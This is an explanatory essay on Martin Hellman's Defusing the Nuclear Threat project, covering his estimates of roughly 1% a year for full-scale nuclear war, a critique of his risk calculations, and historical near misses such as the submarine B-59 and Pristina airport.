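# Martin Hellman's Defusing the Nuclear Threat project and his essays on the risk of nuclear war

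## What is Defusing the Nuclear Threat, and what does it ask for?

Defusing the Nuclear Threat is a website and a campaign for research that Martin Hellman, an American electrical engineer and cryptographer, started in 2007 and 2008. Hellman wants independent scientific bodies to estimate how likely nuclear deterrence is to fail. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The United States and Russia each hold back because each expects the other's retaliation to destroy it. Hellman believes that nobody has properly estimated the risk of failure, and that the United States therefore sets its nuclear policy without knowing how dangerous that policy already is. The failure that most concerns him is a full-scale nuclear war, as distinct from the use of one or a few weapons.

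Hellman made his name by inventing public key cryptography with Whitfield Diffie and Ralph Merkle in the mid-1970s. In this method, anyone may know the key that enciphers a message, but only the recipient holds the key that deciphers it. Secure internet payments rely on the method, and it won Hellman and Diffie the 2015 Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. Hellman joined the Stanford faculty in 1971 and became professor emeritus in 1996, according to his Stanford University home page, *Martin E. Hellman*. He said in the K1 Project's *Navigating and Spreading Awareness About Nuclear Risk* (2016) that he later turned to nuclear risk because he wanted to be sure "there was still a world to do electronic funds transfers in".

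The change began in 1980, when he joined a "quest for meaning" group run by the Stanford professor Harry Rathbun and his wife Emilia (*How Risky Is Deterrence?*, Stanford Magazine, 2008). Hellman credits his own wife, Dorothie, with getting him to go. In 1982 he took eighteen months of unpaid leave to volunteer for the group, according to Blackman's 2009 article for Stanford, *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think*. He also started a project with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and in 1984 the couple traveled to the Soviet Union to meet its scientists, who could not speak freely until Mikhail Gorbachev lifted censorship. Those contacts led to *Breakthrough: Emerging New Thinking*, which Hellman edited with Anatoly Gromyko of Moscow and which appeared in Russian and English in 1987. Its thesis was that humanity would either end war or be destroyed by it. Public interest declined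 as the Cold War faded, and Hellman spent some years working on ethnic tension at Stanford instead.

### The site and the writings

Hellman returned to the nuclear issue because of a disagreement he noticed in the autumn of 2007. He told Stanford Magazine that people like himself found the danger so obvious that they had never bothered to analyze it, while others looked at six decades without a world war and put the danger near zero. He thought a numerical estimate of the risk might bring the two camps together. The site was up by 6 April 2008, when users of the technology forum Slashdot (2008) discussed it.

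It is less clear whether Hellman still maintains the site. In a 2021 book on nuclear risk, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory described it as a compendium "developed and maintained by Dr. Hellman". But on his home page, he lists Defusing the Nuclear Threat under work "circa 2010" and a later project, Rethinking National Security, as current. The site seems to be a record of earlier work that he kept available after turning his attention elsewhere.

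Hellman published the first of his main writings, *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence*, in March 2008 in the magazine of Tau Beta Pi, the American engineering honor society. *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* puts rough numbers on the steps of a single route to war, a crisis over Cuba. He drafted a second essay, for readers without mathematics, in May 2008 and was revising it in August while Russia and Georgia fought. It opens with a glider skimming a runway. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group, republished it from his site.

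In *How risky is nuclear optimism?*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Hellman (2011) proposed that Congress request a risk analysis of nuclear war from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. The Academies were then studying the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and Hellman pointed out that a study of nuclear war has to come before the disaster.

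Hellman used the same material in a one-unit Stanford course while running a related effort to create what he called a "pocket of nuclear awareness" at the university. One course handout listed almost two dozen assumptions behind American nuclear policy that he thought needed a second look. These questions grew into a report, *Rethinking National Security* (Hellman, 2019), which brought them to a wider public through the Federation of American Scientists. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) returned to the events of 1962 in light of the war in Ukraine.

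### How Hellman states the risk

Hellman expresses the danger as an annualized probability, the chance that a full-scale nuclear war happens in a given year. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, his chapter in the Johns Hopkins book, he refuses to speak of "the probability of a nuclear war" because, he argues, the phrase has no meaning without a period of time.

The time horizon is one divided by the annualized probability, so Hellman's own estimate of about 1% a year gives a horizon of about 100 years. War could happen in any of those years. At a steady 1% a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

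Hellman often shortens "annualized probability" to "the risk", although engineers usually define risk to include both the probability of an accident and the harm it would do. He leaves out the harm on purpose. He reasons that a full-scale nuclear war would be so destructive that only a very small probability could be acceptable, whatever the exact number of deaths.

The true chance of nuclear war also varies from year to year. It was highest in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. The United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles on Cuba, and the two governments came close to war before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them. Hellman thinks the worst month of that crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of the total risk between 1955 and 2021. Because nobody can predict when the next such month will come, he uses a single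 constant figure for the future.

### The missing baseline

The argument for a study has changed little since 2008:

1. Defenders of present nuclear policy reject even small changes to it as too risky.
2. To call a change too risky is to compare it with the risk of leaving things alone, which is the baseline.
3. Nobody has estimated the baseline.
4. Somebody should therefore estimate it before anyone rules the changes out.

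Hellman illustrates his claim about defenders of the status quo with the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would prohibit all nuclear test explosions. Opponents in the United States have called the treaty too dangerous to accept. Hellman thinks such objections share a belief that deterrence has kept the peace since 1945 and should therefore be left alone. He told Blackman that people who reason this way "are implicitly assuming that the current approach is risk free".

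*Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (Hellman, 2020), a submission to a National Academies study ordered by Congress, gives the fullest account of why the baseline has to come first. It discusses ten proposals by William Perry, a former secretary of defense, and his co-author Tom Collina, including ending the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons and retiring all land-based missiles. Other experts oppose these steps because they think the changes would make war more likely. Without saying who is right, Hellman says that a step that would be dangerous if the present probability of war were 0.0001% a year might be highly desirable if it were 1%.

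For example, suppose a reform could backfire and add 0.01 percentage points to the annual probability. If the baseline is 0.0001%, that mistake multiplies the risk by about a hundred, while even a perfect reform could remove only 0.0001 points. If the baseline is 1%, the same mistake raises it to 1.01%, but a reform that cut the risk by a tenth would remove 0.1 points, ten times what the mistake would add.

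This is a good argument for finding out the baseline risk, but it doesn't support everything Hellman concludes from it. In 2008 he asked how anyone could reject alternatives as too risky without knowing the present risk. Sometimes a strategist can, because they may have sound reasons to think a particular step would raise the chance of war without knowing what that chance is, just as a doctor can advise against a drug that raises blood pressure before measuring the patient's. The baseline shows how much there is to gain from change, and so how much risk a reform might justify.

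Hellman's evidence that no baseline existed is that he searched the literature and consulted specialists in risk analysis, national security and nuclear weapons, and found no study that estimated how often deterrence should be expected to fail. In the abstract of the 2008 paper, he states without qualification that no risk analyses of deterrence existed before it. Hellman (2012), in the course handout *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, more cautiously calls the paper "what appears to be the first". The cautious wording is better, since a search of this kind would miss classified work.

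### What the studies are for

By 2008, seven prominent people had asked the international scientific community, in a signed statement, to carry out in-depth risk analyses and to raise an alarm "if the results so indicate". Hellman wants the studies to determine whether society's inaction is justified. If it is not, they would also draw attention to the problem and identify the most likely ways for deterrence to fail, so that a second phase of work on solutions could start with those.

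Hellman presents the project as neutral. He told Stanford Magazine that it takes no position on the test ban, on abolishing nuclear weapons or on world peace, and that research might or might not show that some of those goals are necessary. Asking for a study also has a tactical appeal, since he saw no way for opponents to attack it as reckless, as they can a treaty.

Hellman already expected the studies to find far too much risk, so he was not quite neutral himself. He told supporters of the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which works for abolition, that the world could halve the threat repeatedly, reaching a thousandth of the original risk after ten halvings. Along the way, the world could discover whether abolition was necessary without his ever having called for it. The Stanford Daily's *Focusing on the nuclear threat* described his aim more bluntly, reporting that he launched the site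 to begin moving people from reliance on deterrence to insistence on disarmament. His hopes do not count against the request, though, because he was asking other people to do the analysis, and they could find the risk to be small.

### What an estimate would decide

Two former secretaries of defense took opposing positions on nuclear weapons. James Schlesinger, who held the office in the 1970s, told an interviewer in 2009 that the United States would need a strong nuclear deterrent "more or less in perpetuity". Robert McNamara, who held it during the Cuban missile crisis, said in the 2003 documentary *The Fog of War* that "the indefinite combination of human fallibility and nuclear weapons will destroy nations". Hellman takes Schlesinger to mean that the risk is acceptable and McNamara to mean that it is not.

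If the annual chance of war is *p* and stays constant, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For any *p* above zero, this falls toward zero over time, so deterrence cannot last forever. The rate of decline is what matters, and Hellman tries two values of *p*. The first is one in 100 million a year, which he likens to the chance of an asteroid strike large enough to cause extinction. Over an 85-year life, the total risk is less than one in a million, which he would accept. The second is 1% a year. Since 0.99⁸⁵ is about 0.43, a child born today would then have a 57% chance of living to see a nuclear war.

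The two values differ by a factor of a million, so Hellman thinks that even an estimate accurate only to within one or two powers of ten would be worth having. It could show which of the two men was closer to the truth.

An answer in the middle would be harder to use because it would have to be compared with an acceptable risk, the highest annualized probability that society would tolerate once it knew the stakes. No such figure exists for nuclear war. Hellman asked the National Academies committee whether 0.01% a year would be acceptable, or 0.001%, but did not give his own answer.

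Schlesinger can also be read as saying that a country will *need* a deterrent without claiming that deterrence is safe. Someone could believe that the risk is serious but that giving up the weapons would be worse, because rivals might cheat or conventional wars might return. A high estimate of the risk would make that position uncomfortable, but to refute it Hellman would also need to estimate the risk in a world without the deterrent.

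### Rethinking National Security

In the 2019 report, Hellman turns from the odds that deterrence will fail to the beliefs that keep it in place. He begins with proof by contradiction, a method from mathematics. In 1945 the United States was secure from attack. It has since spent trillions of dollars on its security, yet an enemy could now destroy it in under an hour. He argues that a result this absurd means at least one of the underlying assumptions is false. The logic is loose, and he concedes that other factors contributed. A country could make good decisions throughout and still become vulnerable because other countries learned to build the same weapons. The report is more useful as a list of questions than as a proof.

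The main question is whether national security is becoming inseparable from global security. Hellman's leading example is North Korea, whose leaders feared an American attack, had watched the United States help to overthrow Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi, and wanted a weapon that could reach the American homeland. "Paradoxically, the more secure North Korea feels, the less threatened we are," he told The Stanford Daily (*'Rethinking National Security' report asks U.S. citizens to consider global security*, 2019). He also disputes the belief, which President Obama voiced in 2014, that nuclear terrorism is a greater worry than Russia. A terrorist bomb would be unlikely to kill more than 100,000 people, while a war with Russia could kill a billion, so the war would have to be at least 10,000 times less likely than the bomb to be the smaller danger in expected deaths.

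Hellman defends the questioning with much the same argument he used for the risk studies, that it doesn't change any weapons or treaties and so cannot by itself make the country weaker. Disarmament comes late in his sequence of steps. He sets an intermediate goal of 1,000 warheads worldwide, which he notes would still be enough for deterrence. There were 12,700 in 2022, down from a peak of 70,300 in 1986. He expects even the reduction to 1,000 to require a fundamental change in how nations think about security.

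In the same 2022 report, Hellman traces the dangers of nuclear weapons, climate change, cyber warfare and AI to one source. He argues that technology has given humanity "godlike physical power", while people still behave, at best, like irresponsible adolescents. He compares the species to a sixteen-year-old with a new license and a 500-horsepower Ferrari. Public concern about the other technologies gives him hope, because if people see the connection, progress on one danger might speed up progress on the rest. His argument is more a moral diagnosis than an analysis, and AI is its least developed part. He compares nuclear weapons to God's thunderbolts and global warming to Noah's flood, but he offers no comparison for AI and does not discuss how it might change the odds of nuclear war.

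## How does Hellman arrive at about 1% a year?

Hellman has made two arguments about the size of the risk, and the 1% figure comes from the second. In 2008 he multiplied the probabilities of the steps that could lead from a quarrel over Cuba to a full-scale nuclear war, and got a range with an upper end of 0.5% a year. By 2020 he preferred a shorter argument, in which he rules out 10% a year as too high and 0.1% as too low.

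### The 2008 calculation

Engineers use probabilistic risk analysis to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. They break the disaster into smaller failures, some of which have happened, and multiply their chances. Applying this to every possible cause of nuclear war would have taken a large team, so Hellman, working alone, considered only crises over Cuba. He explained the steps to his students in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2012).

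| Step | Hellman's figure | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| An initiating event occurs (one that could start a crisis over Cuba) | 3 in 50 years | 6% a year |
| The event leads to a major crisis | 1 in 3 | 2% a year |
| The crisis crosses the nuclear threshold (someone uses a nuclear weapon) | 10% to 50% | 0.2% to 1% a year |
| The war becomes full-scale | 10% to 50% | 0.02% to 0.5% a year |

All three initiating events were American actions. In 1961 the United States began placing nuclear missiles in Turkey, which helped cause the Cuban missile crisis. In the 1980s President Reagan threatened to blockade Cuba again to stop arms from reaching rebels in El Salvador, although the 1962 settlement had included lifting the blockade. In the 2000s the United States planned a missile defense system in Eastern Europe over Russian objections. Only the missiles in Turkey led to a major crisis, so the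 estimated chance that an initiating event leads to one is one in three.

The number of initiating events doesn't affect the estimated rate of crises. Three events in 50 years, one of which became a crisis, amount to one crisis in 50 years, or 2% a year. If Hellman had found six events but still only one crisis, the rate of events would have doubled and the fraction that became crises would have halved, leaving the same 2%. In his 2021 chapter, he combines the two steps into a single rate of major crises, because fewer parameters leave less room for error or unconscious bias.

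No crisis has crossed the nuclear threshold, so Hellman could not estimate the probability by counting past cases. When such data are missing, risk analysts use expert elicitation, a structured method for collecting and combining experts' probability judgments. Hellman used what he calls a crude form of it, based on what American participants said about the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even", and Robert McNamara feared he would not live to see another Saturday night. But McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the odds at about 1%, and Douglas Dillon, another adviser, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman discounted these two lower estimates because both men were unaware of some of the Soviet nuclear weapons on and around Cuba, so he set the low end of his range at 10%.

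These statements are hard to turn into a probability. Hellman warned in 2022 that the participants sometimes had reasons to play down the danger and sometimes to exaggerate it. It is also unclear whether Kennedy meant conventional or nuclear war. If he meant full-scale nuclear war, his odds already include escalation, and the last step of the calculation counts it a second time. Without that step, the range would be 0.2% to 1% a year. Hellman kept the step because he did not want to look alarmist.

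Hellman's 2008 paper probably put the chance of crossing the threshold at 10% to 50%, although he recalls the range as 1% to 50% in the 2021 chapter. A summary he wrote in 2008 gives the final result as 0.02% to 0.5% a year, which requires 10% to 50%; a lower bound of 1% would have reduced the bottom figure to 0.002%. Blackman also reported 10% to 50% in 2009.

Hellman calls the result a lower bound because it counts only wars that start over Cuba. That is right only if his figures for Cuba are not too high. He also chose the one place where a crisis this severe has occurred, so adding other places might raise the total less than "lower bound" suggests. J. Wesley Hines, a nuclear engineer at the University of Tennessee, read the calculation for the magazine IEEE Spectrum and thought the method justified. In the passage quoted on Slashdot, he added that "some could argue with the numbers".

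### Ruling out 10% and 0.1%

Hellman's 2020 submission to the National Academies credits James Scouras of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory with suggesting that a simpler argument would be more suitable at this stage than a full risk analysis. Scouras thought a full analysis would need great care to keep biases from affecting the answer. The simpler argument estimates the risk only to the nearest power of ten, so an answer of 1% covers everything from about 0.3% to 3%.

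At 10% a year, the world would have needed extraordinary luck to get through 60 years without a nuclear war, since the chance would have been 0.9⁶⁰, or less than one in 500. Hellman gives one in 400 in the 2022 report because he uses a slightly different model, in which wars occur at random, on average once every ten years.

To rule out 0.1% a year, Hellman imagines present policies continuing for 1,000 years. He counts one major crisis in the 66 years from 1955 to 2021, which makes about 15 in 1,000 years, and he thinks at least one of the 15 would probably end in nuclear war. He says that changes in the world over that time are irrelevant, because he uses the 1,000 years only to work out today's annual rate.

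That leaves 1% a year, which implies a 57% chance of a full-scale nuclear war within an 85-year life. The chance would be about 23% at the low end of the range (0.3% a year) and 92% at the high end (3%). William Perry, the former secretary of defense, who has a doctorate in mathematics, told Hellman in June 2021 that he agreed with the estimate.

Hellman has a strong case against 10% a year but a much weaker one against 0.1%. The 66 years of peace don't count against 0.1%, because they would have a 94% chance of happening at that rate and only a 52% chance at 1%, so his case rests entirely on the imagined crises. But a risk of 0.1% a year implies a 63% chance of at least one war in 1,000 years, so someone who believes in 0.1% can agree with Hellman that one of the 15 crises would probably end in war. To rule out 0.1%, he has to show that each crisis is considerably more likely to end in war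 than the roughly 7% chance that 0.1% a year implies.

His own numbers give a higher risk, but still below 1%. If there is one crisis in 66 years, a 10% chance that it leads to war gives a risk of 0.15% a year, and a 50% chance gives 0.76%. The upper figure rounds to 1%, but the lower one rounds to the 0.1% that he says he has excluded. Crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis would produce a risk of 1% a year by themselves only if two out of three ended in full-scale war.

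In 2022 Hellman put the chance of war in such a crisis at "greater than 10%" and said humanity would not have much chance of surviving ten of them. If the chance of war is exactly 10%, humanity would survive ten crises about a third of the time. If it is 20%, humanity would survive ten 11% of the time, which is closer to what he describes, and the annual risk becomes 0.3%, at the bottom of his range.

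The rest of the 1% would have to come from other routes to war. Hellman suggests adding lesser crises and lists six from the two decades before 2021: the September 11 attacks, the invasion of Iraq, the war in Georgia, NATO's attack on Libya, the Ukraine crisis of 2014 and Russian meddling in the 2016 American election. Suppose major crises contribute 0.15% a year. Six lesser crises in 20 years could supply the missing 0.85 points only if each had nearly a 3% chance of ending in full-scale nuclear war. That seems far too high for Libya or the election meddling. False alarms and accidents would add some risk, but he does not estimate how much. His evidence supports a few tenths of a percent a year better than it supports 1%.

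The crisis rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single event. If major crises happened once every 200 years on average, there would be a 28% chance of seeing at least one in 66 years. If they happened every 20 years, there would be a 16% chance of seeing no more than one. The true risk could therefore be several times lower or higher than calculated here.

### Guesswork, old evidence and a constant rate

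Critics can fairly call the last two steps of the 2008 calculation guesses. Hellman admits that they are subjective, but points out that people who reject the calculation also rely on guesses, which they don't have to defend. Anyone who disagrees with his 6% or his 10% to 50% can say why and offer a better number. He takes this view from George Apostolakis, an MIT specialist who thinks risk analysis improves through review and should inform decisions without dictating them. In the 2021 chapter, Hellman also suggests that a study could estimate only how often major crises occur, and try to make them rarer. This would avoid putting a probability on something that has never happened.

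This is a good reason to do the exercise, but it doesn't make the result accurate. Although explicit guesses are easier to correct, there may be no evidence to correct them with.

A related objection is that 1962 may be a poor guide to the present. In his handout, Hellman goes through the steps and finds that some changes since then lower the risk and others raise it. Modern weapons have better safeguards against unauthorized use, though commanders would want to remove them in a serious crisis. Kennedy had almost a week to think before the public knew about the missiles, and his adviser George Ball later said that a decision within the first 48 hours would almost certainly have been the wrong one. Hellman doubts that the press would keep such a secret today. His hunch is that a full study would find the odds little changed.

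His use of a constant rate is easier to defend, because swings from year to year hardly affect the risk over a lifetime as long as the average is right. But if the average fell over the coming decades, the 57% would be too high, and if it rose, the 57% would be too low.

Hellman also told the National Academies committee that he had informally polled about 1,000 people in his audiences over ten years, and that the vast majority thought 10% a year too high and 0.1% too low. He says a more formal poll in 2018 found much the same. This is weak evidence, because most of these people had no special knowledge of nuclear weapons, and people who are unsure tend to avoid the extremes of whatever scale they are offered. The polls do show that ordinary people don't find his estimate absurd, which helps his campaign.

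### The war in Ukraine

Hellman raised his estimate after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In the report he published that October, he put the risk of a major nuclear war at about 1% a month for as long as the fighting continued. He compares the risk to playing Russian roulette with one of six chambers loaded, about once every 15 years at 1% a year and roughly once a year at 1% a month.

He gives four main reasons:

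- American intelligence had helped Ukraine to sink the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea fleet, and to kill about a dozen Russian generals.
- Perry thought the use of a single nuclear weapon was more likely than it had been during the Cuban missile crisis.
- If Russia did use one, the United States might well attack Russian forces with conventional weapons, as the political scientist Scott Sagan and General David Petraeus had advocated.
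- Most Americans blamed the war on Russia alone, which Hellman considered too simple and therefore dangerous.

These are good reasons to think the risk had risen, but none shows that it had risen tenfold. Perry was talking about one weapon, not a full-scale war. Hellman chose "1% a month" over the roughly equivalent 10% a year because it emphasized the need to end the war quickly, and he added that even 10% a month "might be argued", which leaves a wide range open. The lack of a nuclear war since then doesn't rule out 1% a month, because at that rate the world would have a 70% chance of getting through three years.

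### Other estimates

Most other estimates of the risk of nuclear war fall between a few tenths of a percent and a little over 1% a year, though they are not all estimates of the same thing. In *What Are the Odds*, Lundgren (2013) put the total chance of nuclear war over the previous 66 years at more than 50%, counting three routes: a crisis, an accident or misperception, and a conventional war that escalates. At a constant rate, that is slightly over 1% a year, which is close to Hellman's figure but includes routes that Hellman left out in 2008.

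Graves, in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, counted two major crises, the 1962 crisis and a 1983 Soviet false alarm. He estimated an 11% chance of nuclear war over the next 40 years, or about 0.3% a year. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* combined the historical record with the views of experts and forecasters, and estimated the risk at 1.1% a year for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia. Hellman mainly has the latter in mind, so 0.38% is the better comparison, and it is near the bottom of his range.

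Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) studied inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia, which could begin if one side wrongly believed it was under attack. A wiki article, also called *Time to nuclear Armageddon*, lists their range as 0.0001% to 7% a year. If the risk had been 7% a year throughout the nuclear age, there would almost certainly have been a war by now. Their estimate is not fully independent of Hellman's, because they took some of their inputs from him, including the chance of a crisis between the two countries.

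All of these estimates draw on the same few crises, so their similar results are weak evidence that they are right. Forecasters usually improve by comparing many predictions with what happened, but the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) explains that they cannot do so here because countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war. In that war, the threat of nuclear weapons could not have deterred Japan, which did not know in 1945 that they existed. Scouras, whose advice Hellman took, considers the existing estimates "all of questionable validity" because they rest on intuition or on very simple analysis.

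### How much risk would be acceptable?

Even a rough estimate might be enough if it were far above what people would tolerate. To give students a sense of scale, Hellman converted the time horizon for nuclear war into more familiar dangers, assuming that a war would kill most people:

| Time horizon | Annual risk | Equivalent number of nuclear plants around your town | Equivalent skydiving |
|---|---|---|---|
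| 100 years | 1% | 10,000 | 3 times a day |
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 1,000 | Twice a week |
| 10,000 years | 0.01% | 100 | Once a month |
| 100,000 years | 0.001% | 10 | Once a year |

The skydiving column uses a death rate of one in 100,000 jumps, so a thousand jumps a year, or about three a day, carry a 1% risk. The other comparison assumes that a modern nuclear plant has at most a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure each year, which is a design goal and not an observed accident rate. Hellman excludes Chernobyl because its reactor had no containment vessel, but the reactors that melted down at Fukushima in 2011 had containment. If real plants fail more often than their designers intend, the table's plant numbers are too large.

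Hellman suspects that the vast majority of people would insist on a time horizon of at least 10,000 years, and that most would want a longer one. He told the National Academies committee that the limit might also depend on the period, since people might accept a risk for a decade that they would not accept for a century.

He found a more precise standard in the history of weapons safety. In 1955 the US Army suggested that accidental nuclear explosions on American soil should be no more frequent than natural disasters that did similar damage. For a hydrogen bomb, this came to one chance in 100,000 a year. A 1957 report from Sandia, the weapons laboratory, built on the Army's work and set the limit so that expected deaths from an accidental explosion would be no greater than the number of Americans killed by natural disasters each year.

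In a post for the Federation of American Scientists, Hellman applied the Sandia standard to full-scale nuclear war and got a limit of about 0.0005% a year, or one war in 200,000 years. That limit follows if, for example, disasters kill 500 Americans a year and a war would kill 100 million. His estimate of 1% is 2,000 times the limit, and even the lowest figure from his 2008 calculation, 0.02%, is 40 times the limit.

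Hellman admits that the standard is open to question. It was meant for accidents with America's own bombs, which benefit no one, whereas supporters of deterrence believe that deterrence prevents wars. If they are right, a country might reasonably accept more risk than the Sandia standard allows. On the other hand, counting only expected American deaths leaves out everyone else and the possibility that civilization would not recover.

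## What do near misses show, and why does Hellman warn of complacency?

Fifty years without a nuclear war rule out only very high annual risks. In the gliding essay that the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation republished, Hellman compares each year to the toss of a weighted coin, where heads means war. Someone who gets fifty tails in a row can be 95% confident only that the chance of heads, *p*, is between zero and 6%. The upper limit comes from solving (1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, because at any higher *p* a run of fifty tails would happen less than one time in twenty. Over the 66 years that Hellman counts up to 2021, the limit falls to about 4.4%, but the range still includes both negligible and intolerable risks.

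Hellman treats each year as a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war, and he learns more from the record by asking how the coin landed. If it fell flat on tails every time, the risk is probably low. If it sometimes teetered on its edge before falling, heads was a real possibility. In his 2021 chapter, Hellman says the coin clearly teetered in 1962, and he lists 25 other entries, from the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 to the last days of the Trump presidency in January 2021. The list is uneven, since three of the entries are war games and one is the expansion of NATO, which may have raised the risk but was not an episode that started toward war and stopped.

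### The Concorde

Hellman's model for this kind of reasoning is the Concorde, a supersonic airliner. Before July 2000 it had no fatalities at all, which made it look like the safest plane in the world. The fleet had flown so little that a single crash then made it, statistically, the most dangerous. Hellman breaks the crash into an accident chain of four steps:

1. A tire burst after hitting debris on the runway.
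2. The burst tire ruptured a fuel tank.
3. The leaking fuel caught fire.
4. The fire brought down the plane.

The first two steps had happened before. Concorde tires failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures punctured a fuel tank. Hellman thinks a risk analysis might well have led to the fleet being grounded before anyone died. Engineers could have estimated the likelihood of the last two steps from fires on subsonic airliners and supersonic military aircraft, adjusting for differences in airflow and ignition sources.

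He suggests similar substitutes for the steps toward nuclear war that nobody has seen, including war games and the record of non-nuclear deterrence, which failed in 1914. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 war game, the actual secretary of defense and chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff followed real American war plans and used limited nuclear strikes to shock the Soviet side into a ceasefire. The Soviet side replied with an enormous salvo, and half a billion people died in the game's first exchanges. But Hellman lists only games that ended badly. Nobody can work out how often limited strikes escalate without the results of the other games, which are mostly secret.

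A crisis is also harder to analyze than a tire. A burst tire is easy to identify, and the airlines had enough bursts to count, but Hellman concedes that it is often difficult to say which of two crises was more dangerous. The Concorde example was also chosen with hindsight. Other machines have many small failures and never crash, because the later steps that lead to a crash are very unlikely. Each puncture that did not start a fire was a warning about the tires, but it was also some evidence that punctures seldom start fires.

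### The submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, the worst day of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 near the blockade line dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Washington had sent Moscow its signaling procedure three days earlier, but the Soviet captains later said they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group that collects declassified documents.

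In Hellman's account, the captain thought a world war might have started and ordered his crew to arm the torpedo, but another officer talked him down. Hellman suggests that, if the reports are correct, the torpedo had about a 25% chance of being used, since one of the two officers wanted to use it. That reasoning would give 50%, and he doesn't explain why he halves it.

The reports are hard to reconcile. The most dramatic comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept unit on board. In his recollection, printed in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted that the crew would die but sink all the American ships. Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted two officers and decided to surface. One of the officers was Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff.

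Arkhipov spoke publicly about the incident only once, in 1997, and the National Security Archive (2022) published his account in English for the sixtieth anniversary. He said the submarine had already surfaced, at night, because its batteries were exhausted. American planes flew 20 to 30 meters above the conning tower with searchlights and fired past the boat, blinding and shocking Savitsky. Arkhipov said a commander in that position could have dived and gone to war, but he presented this as hypothetical and did not mention his own role.

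Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, said in a 2012 interview that Savitsky did call for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. By Ketov's account, Savitsky could not get down the narrow stairway because a signaling officer and his equipment were in the way. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

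The National Security Archive treats Savitsky's order as confirmed, and two other crew members support it. But neither they nor Orlov saw the exchange on the tower, and Ketov was not on the submarine. Arkhipov was there, but he was angry that the story had come out and wanted to protect the navy's reputation. Something alarming probably happened, but the evidence is too poor to support a figure like 25%. In Ketov's version, the crew still had to receive the order, dive and prepare the torpedo, with Arkhipov on board to object. According to the Archive, the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedo if an American attack holed the hull, which had not happened.

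### The battlefield weapons in Cuba

The documents give better evidence of a danger on land. The Soviet Union had put short-range nuclear weapons on Cuba to repel an invasion, and the Americans who wanted to invade did not know about them. After learning of the weapons, McNamara said that an invasion force would "almost surely" have been attacked with them, which would have required a nuclear response.

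*Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* draws on Soviet records to show how loosely Moscow controlled these weapons. The defense ministry drafted an order allowing the Soviet commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, to use them if the Americans invaded and he lost contact with Moscow. The order needed two signatures and got only one. But Hellman thinks Pliyev could almost certainly have fired the weapons anyway, because locks that prevent unauthorized use were not yet widespread. Soviet officers there did shoot down an American U-2 spy plane without authorization. However, when Soviet leaders discussed a likely invasion, they first took steps to prevent an accidental nuclear exchange.

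An invasion was a serious possibility. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favored air strikes followed by a landing, and the White House prepared a speech announcing that the strikes had taken place. On 28 October, the day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, the Joint Chiefs still called air attack and invasion the best long-run course. Hellman doesn't estimate the probability that an invasion would have led to nuclear use. That would require estimating both the chance that Kennedy invaded and the chance that Pliyev's forces then used the weapons. Their use after an invasion was probably likely, but the chance of an invasion is much less certain because Kennedy had moved away from the idea within a week.

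This is stronger evidence than the submarine incident. Officials who felt safe in 1962 did so partly because they didn't know an important fact, and officials today may be unaware of others.

### Pristina airport

In June 1999, as NATO peacekeepers entered Kosovo, the American general Wesley Clark gave the British general Sir Mike Jackson an order that Jackson feared would lead to combat with Russian troops at Pristina airport. Both men recall that Jackson refused, saying, "Sir, I'm not starting World War III for you."

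Clark wanted to avoid having to decide whether to shoot down Russian transport planes if they forced their way through NATO airspace, and he expected the Russians to back down when faced with a show of strength. Hellman thinks Clark was probably right about that, but asks how likely it was and what would have followed if he was wrong. Since one of the two generals thought the action worth the risk, Hellman offers 50% as a first estimate of the chance that a different officer in Jackson's place would have obeyed.

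Two generals are a tiny sample, and the 50% covers only the first step. Nuclear war would also have required the Russians to fight, the fighting to become a major crisis, and the crisis to go nuclear. Hellman says these later steps need more analysis. If each had a one in ten chance, the overall chance of nuclear war would be one in 2,000. Pristina is good evidence that NATO could stumble into a clash with Russia after the Cold War, but weak evidence that nuclear war was near.

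### A maneuver that is 99.9% safe

Hellman, a glider pilot, illustrates his warning about complacency with a stunt he chooses not to perform. In a high-speed low pass, the pilot dives from about 2,000 feet, skims the runway at 150 miles an hour, and climbs again to gain enough height to turn and land. The glider has no engine, so the pilot must use the speed from the dive to climb, and a safe landing is guaranteed only if the air is fairly still. A friend of Hellman's had done the maneuver safely many times before he hit a strong downdraft and reached the runway with too little speed. He landed unhurt and gave up low passes.

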